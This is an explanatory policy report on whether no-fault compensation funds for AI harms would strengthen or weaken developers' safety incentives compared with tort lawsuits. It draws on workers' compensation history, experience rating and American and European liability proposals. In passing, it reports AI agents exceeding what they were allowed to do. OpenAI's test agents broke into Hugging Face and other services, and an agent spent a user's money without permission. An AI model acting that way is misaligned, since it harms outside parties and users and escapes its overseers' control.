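# No-fault compensation funds for AI harms and their effect on developers' safety incentives

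## What is a no-fault compensation fund, and how does it differ from suing?

A no-fault compensation fund is a pool of money that pays people harmed by an activity without requiring them to prove that anyone was to blame. The firms that create the risk pay into the fund through insurance premiums or a tax. The best-known American example is workers' compensation, which pays people injured on the job. A smaller federal fund pays people injured by vaccines. A fund for AI harms would collect money from the firms that build AI models (developers) or from the firms and people that put them to use (deployers).

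Where no fund exists, victims rely on private lawsuits to enforce tort liability, the duty to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by the legal economist Shavell (2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

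Lawsuits can compensate victims, and the risk of being sued gives firms a reason to prevent harm. A fund can compensate victims instead, often more reliably. Whether it also gives firms a reason to prevent harm depends on how it charges them.

### One death under three rules

In 1916 a piece of slate fell from the roof of a Virginia coal mine and killed Jim Hurd as he stooped to help move a track tie. *Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) uses the case to compare the law before and after the state adopted workers' compensation.

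Under the negligence rule that applied in 1916, Hurd's family had to show that his employer, the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, had failed to take due care and that this failure caused his death. They had a fairly strong case, since the slate fell in an entryway where the company was responsible for the roof, and Stonega's lawyers thought a court would probably rule against the company. But a final decision could take several years, and a lawyer typically took a quarter to a third of what a family received. Hurd's brother demanded $8,000. After long negotiations, Stonega paid $2,500, half to the widow and half to the infant children.

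If Virginia had applied strict liability, the family would have had to show only that the mine's operations caused the death and how much they had lost. Stonega would have owed the full loss however well it had propped the roof. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, estimate that loss at ten to twenty times a working man's annual earnings, although Virginia capped damages for a death at $5,000. The family would still have needed to sue or threaten to, with the delay and legal fees involved. The court's job would have been easier because, as Shavell points out, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the injurer took. The negligence standard leaves out precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver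 checks the mirror, but a strictly liable injurer still has a reason to take them.

By 1919 Virginia had a no-fault law. Under it, the family would have had to show little more than that Hurd was at work when the slate fell. The statute fixed the payment at $100 for the funeral plus half his weekly earnings, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks, which comes to at most $3,100 over almost six years. The company could not dispute whose fault the accident was, but it could still dispute whether it happened on the job, what Hurd had earned or who his dependants were.

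Before the change, Stonega paid nothing or settled for one or two hundred dollars when its lawyers thought it blameless for a death. Afterward, the same death could cost it $3,100. But the company no longer risked a large verdict, and a death from gross neglect cost it no more than one nobody could have prevented. Fishback and Kantor estimate that, across all accidents, employers paid families one and a half to three times as much as they had under negligence law.

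### The three defences and the bargain that replaced them

It mattered a good deal where the slate fell. Even a negligent employer could escape payment through any of three defences, which lawyers came to call the "unholy trinity":

- **Fellow servant.** The employer owed nothing if another worker caused the accident. Had Hurd died in his own part of the mine because a co-worker failed to prop the roof, his family's claim would have been against the co-worker. American courts took up this rule after a Massachusetts decision of 1842, in which a railroad worker lost his case because a switch tender had caused his injury.
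- **Assumption of risk.** A worker who knew the ordinary dangers of a job had accepted them by taking it, supposedly in return for higher pay. A steeplejack who fell off a steeple would probably have collected nothing.
- **Contributory negligence.** A worker whose own carelessness helped to cause the injury lost the claim. The law professor Spieler (2016), in *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain*, notes that one percent of the fault was enough.

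Under these rules, about 43 percent of the families of men killed at work received nothing from the employer, according to seven surveys from the early 1900s compiled by Fishback and Kantor. The share ranged from 22 percent in a Minnesota sample to 61 percent in Illinois. The average payment, including the families who received nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings. In every survey of causes, investigators blamed the employer for fewer than half of accidents, and negligence law required no payment for the rest, so the unpaid families do not by themselves prove that the law was failing. The small payments are harder to defend. In three of the four samples with detailed figures, fewer than one family in a hundred received more than four years' earnings. Nearly all families settled, because they needed money immediately and the witnesses often worked for the same employer. At Stonega,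 the median payment for a death was only about $200 higher when the company's lawyers thought it might be liable than when they thought it was not.

Employers disliked the system too. Only 25 to 40 percent of their liability insurance premiums reached injured workers, and state legislatures were limiting employers' legal defences. Seven states had done so by 1900 and 23 by 1911, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* (2020). New York passed the first comprehensive compensation law in 1910, ten more states followed in 1911, and Mississippi was the last, in 1948. New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory scheme in 1911, ruling that it took employers' property without any fault on their part. Voters then amended the state constitution, and in 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld a revised law that replaced employers' liability for negligence with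 a duty to pay "moderate and definite compensation in money".

People often call workers' compensation the "grand bargain". Injured workers are assured of medical care and part of their lost wages, but get nothing for pain and suffering. The employer pays whether or not it was at fault, and in return workers may not sue it, a bar lawyers call the exclusive remedy. The bar protects only the party that paid in. Workers can generally still sue an outsider, such as the maker of a defective machine, and some sue their employer by alleging that its conduct was bad enough to count as intentional. The designers of an AI fund would need to decide early how far this protection extends, because a developer, a deployer and a supplier of data or software may all have contributed to one harm.

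Spieler judges that nearly everyone gained something from workers' compensation, and that the biggest losers were perhaps the workers who would have won large jury awards. Insurers got a new market, and employers' costs became predictable. Accident rates fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. Employers also recovered much of their cost by paying lower wages, at least where there was no union. They could do this because they had a contract with the workers they compensated. A developer has no wages to lower when its AI system injures a stranger, so an AI fund would lack one of the things that made workers' compensation acceptable to business.

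### Paying without fault, and paying according to risk

Whether victims must prove fault to be paid is independent of whether the amount a firm pays depends on its own safety, but discussions of no-fault funds often conflate the two.

| | The firm's bill depends on its own safety | The firm's bill does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim must prove fault** | Negligence suit against an uninsured firm | Negligence suit against a firm insured at its industry's average rate |
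| **Victim need not prove fault** | Workers' compensation with premiums tied to the employer's record | Vaccine injury fund |

The vaccine fund is financed by a flat levy, a contribution based on a payer's size or output and not its safety record. The levy is a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, according to *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* by HRSA, the federal agency in charge. A vaccine against three diseases is therefore taxed at $2.25, regardless of who makes it or how many injuries that maker's product has caused. The tax originally followed a risk-based formula, with pertussis vaccines taxed at $4.56, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Current Issues in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. Even then, the rate depended on the type of vaccine, so a manufacturer could not lower it by being more careful than its competitors. A flat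 levy can affect how much of a product firms sell, because it adds to the cost of every unit, but it gives them no reason to make each unit safer.

Most American employers buy their workers' compensation cover from private insurers or state funds, and large ones may insure themselves. Some buy from a mutual insurer, which belongs to the firms it insures. The premium starts from an average rate for the employer's line of business. Experience rating then raises or lowers it according to the firm's own past claims, usually over three years. NCCI, which calculates these adjustments for most states, gives a simplified formula in *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020) that divides the firm's actual losses by the losses expected of a similar firm. A result of 0.8 lowers a $100,000 premium to $80,000, and 1.2 raises it to $120,000.

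In practice, insurers base a firm's premium partly on its own record and partly on the average for its class. As NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* observes, a small employer can go for years without a claim and then have one injury that costs many times its annual premium. Neither the quiet years nor the bad one is strong evidence of how safe it is. The insurer therefore gives the firm's record a weight between 0 and 1, called its credibility, and gives the remaining weight to the class average. If a firm's losses were double what was expected, its premium rises by 80 percent at a credibility of 0.8 and by 10 percent at 0.1. Credibility rises with a firm's size, so a small firm's premium barely responds to anything it does.

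Tying premiums to claims also gives firms a motive for claim suppression, which means trying to keep valid claims from being filed or counted. An employer might pay a doctor's bill itself to keep the injury off its record. NCCI weakens this motive by counting only 30 percent of the cost of claims that involve medical care alone.

Under risk rating, the insurer sets the premium using inspections, tests or models of future harm instead of past claims. For example, it might charge a plant less if an inspector has confirmed that a safety device is in place. This is appealing for a technology with a short record, but it works only as well as the inspector can tell a safe firm from a dangerous one.

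### Insured firms, poor firms and the test for a fund

People have less reason to be careful when insurance will cover the harm they cause, a problem economists call moral hazard. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility that insures its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, it cannot offer a discount for good training, and the utility has less reason to pay for it. Safety equipment is easier to verify, so the insurer can charge less when the utility installs it. Similarly, an outsider can more easily check whether an AI developer has installed a filter than whether its staff took a worrying test result seriously.

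Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such a person also has little reason to insure voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Compulsory contributions overcome that reluctance but create moral hazard. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that insurance requirements tend to improve the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care the insured takes, and to weaken it when they cannot.

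Suppose a developer can spend $40,000 a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. Expected harm falls by $80,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth its price.

Under strict liability, a solvent developer saves the same $80,000 in expected payments. Under negligence it saves $100,000, because a developer that has taken due care owes nothing even if the harm occurs. If the developer has only $450,000 to lose, the safeguard saves it $36,000 under strict liability, which is too little, but still saves it $45,000 under negligence. This is why Shavell thinks the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. Under a flat levy the developer saves nothing. Under experience or risk rating it saves whatever the safeguard takes off its present and future premiums.

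These figures assume that every victim with a good claim sues and recovers in full, which the families of dead miners did not do. If only half of the victims recover anything, and they recover half of their losses, the solvent developer's saving under strict liability drops from $80,000 to $20,000. A fund that cut the developer's premium by $25,000 for the same safeguard would then deter better than the lawsuits it replaced, though the developer would still lose $15,000 by installing the safeguard. The test for a no-fault fund is whether a developer gains more from preventing harm under the fund than under lawsuits as victims actually bring them.

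## What has been proposed for AI, and which rules would it replace?

Whether a no-fault fund would make AI developers more careful depends partly on the law it replaces. As of December 2026, that law is unsettled in the United States and Europe. The leading bills in Congress concern who can sue, whom they can sue and what they must prove. Proposals for funds come mostly from academics and policy researchers and often leave open how much each firm would pay.

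### Existing American law

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that can act on its own to reach a goal.) *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI did not realize its agents were responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed breaches of several other public services. The reported losses were minor, mainly the answers to a test of hacking skill, but an agent could have reached something more valuable.

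The Trump administration wants existing liability law to cover AI harms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also argues that existing law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9 a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

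It is unclear whether existing law can hold anyone liable for harm an AI agent causes. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston. He points out that an agent might do something that would count as a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

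A negligence suit does not require intent, so Hugging Face could try to show that OpenAI took too little care to contain its agents. But courts have few precedents for deciding how careful a developer must be, and the company holds most of the evidence. Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods, is uncertain too, because American courts have usually treated software as a service. No US jury held a carmaker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot or a similar system until August 2025, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

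Porcaro thinks American tort law already has a better rule, strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities, whose risks remain even when people take care. Porcaro would put advanced AI in that category. If a court agreed, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI was careless. Courts may soon have to address some of these questions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

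OpenAI both built the agents and ran them, so Hugging Face knows which company to blame. More often, one firm builds a model and another deploys it, and both influence what it does. The contract between them may matter more than tort law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can barely test the underlying model, let alone fix it. Deployers can do the same to their customers. For example, JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

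A victim who wins a lawsuit may still not be paid if the developer goes bankrupt. Character.ai, a chatbot company that families had sued over harm to their children, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A fund that collects premiums in advance could pay victims even after a developer fails.

### The bills in Congress

Most of the bills would make developers liable only if they had done something wrong. In September 2026, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care usually works much like negligence. The Trump America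 AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would also require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

Senator Josh Hawley's plan would hold developers to a lower standard. At a hearing on September 30, he proposed making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness ordinarily means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill by the next day. According to Stanciuc, the bill's test is whether a developer put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. The bill also covers criminal liability. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

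At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, called for strict liability, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would impose strict liability and make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties need such a law most, because customers can at least read a developer's terms and shop elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

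The difference matters for harms that happen despite good precautions. Suppose OpenAI had used the best containment available and its agents had escaped anyway. Hugging Face would bear its own losses under a duty of care, but the CLAIM Act would make OpenAI pay, which would give it a reason to look for better containment or run fewer dangerous tests.

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for harm its customers cause with a model might prefer to sell the finished service itself. If it gives the model away, it has no revenue from users to cover the risk and often doesn't know who they are. A no-fault fund would face the same difficulty, because it would have to decide what to charge for a model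 that anyone can download, alter and run in private.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January. They are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced models, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could veto them.

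### Europe's new product rules

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, will make European law stricter for software, including AI, by counting it as a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write them into national law, and some are late. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4.

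Lawyers call this "no-fault" liability, but it differs from a no-fault fund because the victim claims from the manufacturer and may have to go to court. The victim need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but generally must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Judges can presume one or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it still controls the software.

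The directive partly settles who pays. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable as its manufacturer, even if it bought the underlying model from someone else. But the directive covers harm to people and their property, not purely financial losses, so a bank customer whose agent made a bad trade could not claim under it. Hugging Face could not claim either, because only individuals can, and because a model that a developer is still testing in-house has not reached the market.

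One little-noticed provision lets member states set up a compensation scheme, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover damages because the liable firm is insolvent or nobody can be held liable. The scheme would pay only these victims and would leave developers' duties unchanged.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have given victims who sue under national negligence rules access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the developer's or deployer's fault caused the outcome. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that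 also covers testing and development, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed. Center-right members replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, is enough. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has taken the same position on the risks from agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

### Proposals for a fund

**Unforeseeable harm.** *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi, 2021) addresses a limit of negligence law, which generally makes people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Some AI systems may cause harm that nobody could have foreseen. Courts might leave these victims with nothing, or stretch the law in ways that investors cannot predict. The paper proposes guarantee schemes like those in finance, where banks pay into a fund that reimburses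 depositors if a bank fails. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money. The fund would pay claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court, and other claims would still go through the courts.

They are concerned mainly with legal certainty and its effect on innovation, rather than deterrence. They also suggest that a fund could steer the direction of AI development, in which case its financing would have to reflect that aim. The financing matters because testing a model makes its dangers more foreseeable, so a developer that tests less may find it easier to call a harm unforeseeable. Negligence law already has this weakness. A fund with a flat levy would compensate victims but leave this weakness in place, while a fund that charged more for poorly tested models could reduce it.

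**Supervised trials.** *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed compensation scheme for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products under a regulator's supervision with temporary relief from some rules. Participating firms usually remain liable for harm to outsiders. Tran argues this is inadequate because legal exemptions can block a victim's claim and opaque systems make it hard to show who was responsible. A small firm, especially in a poorer country, may also be unable to pay. Tran thinks the state should help pay for the harm because it helps create the risk by designing and supervising the trial.

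Tran models the scheme on vaccine injury programs, but a levy on each dose funds the American program, whereas Tran's scheme would use public money. Tran wants to avoid the "chilling effect" of placing strict liability on private firms alone, but does not settle whether the scheme would replace lawsuits or how the state and the firms would divide the cost. If taxpayers paid everything and victims could not sue, a firm would save no compensation costs by preventing harm. Its incentive would have to come from the regulator's power to stop the trial. The regulator would be well placed to inspect, and a government that had to pay for accidents would have some reason to supervise properly.

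In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund. A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed could receive limited liability in return. The Parliament left open whether there should be one fund or several, and whether contributors should pay once when a robot went on sale or throughout its life. A registration number would link each robot to its fund. Like the workers' compensation bargain, the proposal offered contributors protection from lawsuits, but it did not tie contributions to safety records. A single fee at sale would be a particularly weak safety incentive, because a developer could not lower it by fixing a problem later. The Commission's 2022 liability proposals did not include such a fund.

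**Automated vehicles.** The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin set out the most developed design in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance a fund for people injured in the operation of those vehicles. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and the fund would largely replace tort claims for bodily injury. Abraham and Rabin argue that asking which driver was careless makes little sense once software does the driving, and that asking whether a self-learning program had a defective design would be slow and expensive. They also argue that manufacturers should bear the cost of accidents because they control the vehicles' safety.

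How strongly this would deter any one manufacturer depends on how the fund divides its costs. Suppose a company with 10 percent of the market prevents injuries that would have cost the fund $1 million. If each company pays for the injuries its own vehicles cause, the company saves the full $1 million. If the fund divides its total costs by market share, the company saves $100,000 and its competitors save the other $900,000.

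Haykel compares three policies for harm from AI agents: tort liability (the "stick"), immunity from liability for developers that accept audits and disclose information (the "carrot"), and no-fault compensation (the "net"), which in its pure form involves no liability. Haykel credits liability with deterring harm and conditional immunity with preventing it through oversight, but describes no-fault compensation mainly as quick relief for victims. Haykel concludes that policymakers should look for ways to combine the three.

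In one of Haykel's examples, an OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission in 2025. Hardly anyone would sue over that sum, so neither negligence nor strict liability gives the developer much reason to prevent such errors, even if the agent makes thousands of them. In another, Jake Moffatt took Air Canada to a tribunal after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discounted fare, and won 15 months after the conversation. A fund that handled small claims quickly and cheaply would help people in both situations. It would also record how often each product went wrong, which an insurer would need to know to adjust a developer's premium.

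| Proposal | Who pays | Does the bill vary with the payer's safety? | Are lawsuits barred? | Who inspects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Erdélyi and Erdélyi** | Industry, at least in part | Depends on the fund's wider aims | No | Regulators, outside the fund |
| **Tran** | The state, perhaps with firms | Not if the state pays | Undecided | The sandbox regulator |
| **European Parliament** | Makers, programmers, owners or users | No link proposed | No, but liability is limited | No inspector for the fund |
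| **Abraham and Rabin** | Vehicle manufacturers | Only if payments follow each maker's own claims | Largely, for bodily injury | Vehicle safety regulators, outside the fund |
| **Haykel's "net"** | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Yes, in its pure form | Auditors, if combined with the "carrot" |

Abraham and Rabin's fund is the closest to workers' compensation and also the narrowest, since it covers only vehicle crashes. A crash has a known time and place, and investigators can identify the vehicles involved. Someone who loses a job because of a flawed AI screening tool may never learn that AI was involved, and a general fund would have to decide whether losing the job counts as an injury.

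Tran's scheme is closer to public insurance, and the European Parliament's could easily have become a flat levy. Other proposals put more weight on pricing and inspection. Cristian Trout has proposed both nuclear-style liability and a government indemnity with risk-based fees. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Another proposal would create a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers.

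### What a fund would displace

The same fund could strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on what victims could otherwise recover. Suppose an AI agent causes $1 million of harm, and the resulting claims on a fund raise the developer's premiums by $300,000. If victims would have recovered an average of $100,000 through lawsuits, because most could not prove negligence, the fund triples what the developer pays. If a strict liability law would have let them recover $600,000, the fund halves what the developer pays. The first case is probably closer to American law today, though too few cases have been decided to give a reliable figure.

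An American fund that barred lawsuits would also have to address state law, because state courts and legislatures make most tort law. Congress could override state claims, but that would remove rights that victims already have. A fund that left those claims in place would be easier to enact, but developers would have less reason to support it, because they would pay premiums and could still be sued.

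The history of workers' compensation suggests that companies are more likely to accept a no-fault system once they face a greater risk of losing in court. Employers accepted one after many states had weakened their legal defenses, which made protection from lawsuits more valuable to them. AI developers have little reason to pay for such protection while it remains doubtful that courts would hold them liable. A law like the CLAIM Act would give them a reason, but victims would then have stronger claims to give up in exchange for compensation.

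## When does a premium deter as strongly as a lawsuit?

When an AI system causes an extra dollar of harm, its developer may end up paying the whole dollar, part of it or nothing. The larger the share the developer pays, the more it gains from preventing the harm. A fund deters as strongly as lawsuits if it makes the developer pay at least as large a share as lawsuits would.

### The share that comes back

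With lawsuits, the developer's expected share of the harm is q × d, where q is the chance that a victim recovers damages and d is the damages as a fraction of the harm. If three victims in ten recover damages, and courts award them 20 percent more than they lost, the developer pays an average of 0.3 × 1.2, or 36 cents, per dollar of harm. A court cannot collect more than the developer's assets.

Courts could make up for a low q by raising d. As Shavell points out, if injurers pay only 30 percent of the time, damages of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the harm would make their expected payment equal the harm. Courts often award less than that, and a firm would need assets of about 3.3 times the harm to pay.

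Victims claim for only a fraction r of the harm, because some never learn what hurt them and others decide not to file. The fund then pays only a fraction c of each claimed loss, because funds usually leave out pain and suffering and some lost income. The fund therefore pays r × c dollars for each dollar of harm.

The second step is the premium, which depends on Z, the credibility of the firm's record. If the firm makes up a share s of the pool, a simplified premium rule is:

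premium = Z × (the firm's claims) + (1 − Z) × s × (the pool's claims)

Now let the firm's claims rise by a dollar. The first part of the premium rises by Z. The pool's claims also rise by a dollar, since they include the firm's, so the second part rises by (1 − Z)s. The share of each dollar of harm that comes back to the firm is therefore:

r × c × [Z + (1 − Z)s]

With a flat levy, Z is zero, which leaves r × c × s. A developer with a fifth of the pool pays a fifth of the claims it causes. Even this assumes that the fund adjusts the levy to match its claims. The rate of the American vaccine tax, by contrast, stays the same until Congress changes it.

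The incentive also depends on the pool's size. In a workers' compensation pool with thousands of employers, s is close to zero for nearly all of them, so almost all of the incentive must come from Z. In a pool of five equal developers, each would have an s of 0.2, so even a flat levy would have some effect.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a developer can spend $3 million on a precaution that prevents $8 million of expected harm. Under lawsuits, q is 0.3 and d is 1.2. Under the fund, victims claim for 60 percent of the harm (r = 0.6), the fund pays 70 percent of each claimed loss (c = 0.7), and the developer makes up a fifth of the pool (s = 0.2).

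| Regime | Share of each dollar of harm that returns | Saving from the precaution | Does it pay? | Harm that $1 of precaution must prevent to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawsuits** | 36 cents | $2.88 million | No | $2.78 |
| **Fund, Z = 0 (flat levy)** | 8 cents | $0.67 million | No | $11.90 |
| **Fund, Z = 0.5** | 25 cents | $2.02 million | No | $3.97 |
| **Fund, Z = 0.9** | 39 cents | $3.09 million | Yes | $2.59 |

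Society would gain $5 million from the precaution, but the developer profits from it only under the fund with a credibility of 0.9, and then by just $90,000. The fund deters more strongly than lawsuits once credibility exceeds about 0.82, but this precaution isn't worth buying for the developer until credibility reaches about 0.87.

The result depends heavily on how well lawsuits work. If only one victim in ten recovered, lawsuits would return $0.96 million, and the fund would match them at a credibility of just 0.11. If a strict liability law let six in ten recover their exact losses, lawsuits would return $4.8 million. The fund could not match that, because even at a credibility of 1 it returns only r × c, or 42 cents on the dollar. Better pricing cannot make a fund deter as strongly as the lawsuits it replaces if its r × c is smaller than their q × d.

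A fund could get around this limit by charging more than it pays out. If it charged the developer $2.38 for each dollar of its claims, the developer would bear the whole cost of the harm at full credibility. This is Shavell's remedy for injurers who escape liability, applied to premiums. The fund could spend the surplus on victims whose injuries nobody can trace.

Delay also weakens deterrence. If premiums respond a year after the harm and the developer discounts future costs at 10 percent, the saving at a credibility of 0.9 falls from $3.09 million to $2.81 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Lawsuits often take even longer to impose costs on the developer.

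Higher workers' compensation benefits may lead workers to take less care or file more claims, but they also raise the cost of an injury to the employer, most of all when the employer's premium depends on its own injury record. Because premiums depend more on this record at large firms, Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, expected higher benefits to increase injuries less at those firms. Data from 25 manufacturing industries supported this for injuries as a whole, and less clearly for injuries that caused lost workdays.

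### Lawsuits often reach firms as premiums too

The figure of 36 cents assumes that the developer pays damages itself, but most defendants don't. Shavell reports in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that insurers covered about $61 billion of the $65 billion in American tort payments in 1990. Danzon (1985) observes in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* that doctors carry virtually complete malpractice cover, although theory predicts that insurers would make them bear part of each loss.

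For an insured developer, the lawsuit share shrinks in the same way as the fund's. Suppose the liability insurer gives the developer's record a credibility of 0.5, and the developer is a negligible part of the insurer's business. Lawsuits then return 18 cents on the dollar instead of 36, and the precaution saves the developer $1.44 million. Under a fund with the same credibility, it saves $2.02 million, so the fund deters better than the lawsuits it replaces.

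*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen by then, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations, though insurers were starting to write exclusions. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any one claim. A fund would therefore mostly replace one premium with another for everyday harms, but for catastrophes it would replace lawsuits against a largely uninsured developer.

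Partial cover can preserve some of the incentive when an insurer cannot see how careful a firm is. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. A fully covered firm saves nothing by taking it. A firm with only $60,000 of cover still has $40,000 at stake, so the precaution cuts its expected loss by $1,200, which is more than the precaution costs.

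A fund could use partial cover to make up for low credibility. If the developer in the invented example had to repay the fund 40 percent of every claim, the precaution would save the developer $2.55 million at a credibility of 0.5, up from $2.02 million. The developer would also need to have the money when the claim arrived.

### Negligence rewards only the precautions courts ask for

The lawsuit formula fits strict liability better than negligence, because it ignores the fact that a developer who meets the standard of care owes nothing under negligence. Suppose the developer's expected harm is $10 million without the precaution and $2 million with it. If courts consider the precaution part of reasonable care, a developer that skips it can expect to pay 36% of the $10 million, or $3.6 million, while one that adopts it pays nothing. That saving exceeds the precaution's $3 million cost, so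 in this example negligence gives the developer enough incentive to adopt it, while strict liability and most versions of the fund do not.

If courts do not require the precaution, a developer that meets their standard in other ways owes nothing whether or not it takes the precaution. Taking it therefore saves the developer nothing, which is less than it would save under a flat levy.

Shavell lists research and development among the things that are hard to write into a standard of care. A court might fault a developer for skipping a test that all its competitors run, but it is much less likely to fault one for failing to invent a better test. A fund that charged developers for the harm they caused would reward that invention even if no judge knew about it. But if the standard of care is uncertain and courts sometimes mistake careful conduct for negligence, a firm may take more care than is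 worthwhile to avoid a wrong verdict.

### How much of the activity to carry on

The amount of harm depends on how much a firm does as well as on how carefully it does it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this distinction between activity levels and care with drivers and pedestrians. A driver who obeys every rule will still occasionally hit someone. Under negligence, the careful driver never pays for those accidents, so may drive on a whim. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them and makes only the trips that are worth the risk. Taxi companies under strict liability would add the expected cost to their fares, and people would take fewer taxis.

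An AI developer's activity includes how many agents it runs and how many risky experiments it conducts. Suppose that even well-run agents cause $10 of harm per thousand tasks. A negligence rule adds nothing to the price of those tasks. Strict liability adds $3.60 if the developer ends up paying 36 cents of each dollar of harm. The hypothetical fund adds $4.20, even if every developer pays the same rate.

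But a flat levy limits safer firms' activity as much as that of more harmful firms. If one developer's agents cause $5 of harm per thousand tasks and an equally large competitor's agents cause $15, both firms pay $4.20 per thousand tasks. If premiums were based fully on each firm's own record, they would pay $2.10 and $6.30, and customers would have a reason to switch to the safer product.

American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should not require the activity to be uncommon. That requirement could hinder Porcaro's proposal to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, because a great many people use the most powerful models, even though few companies train them.

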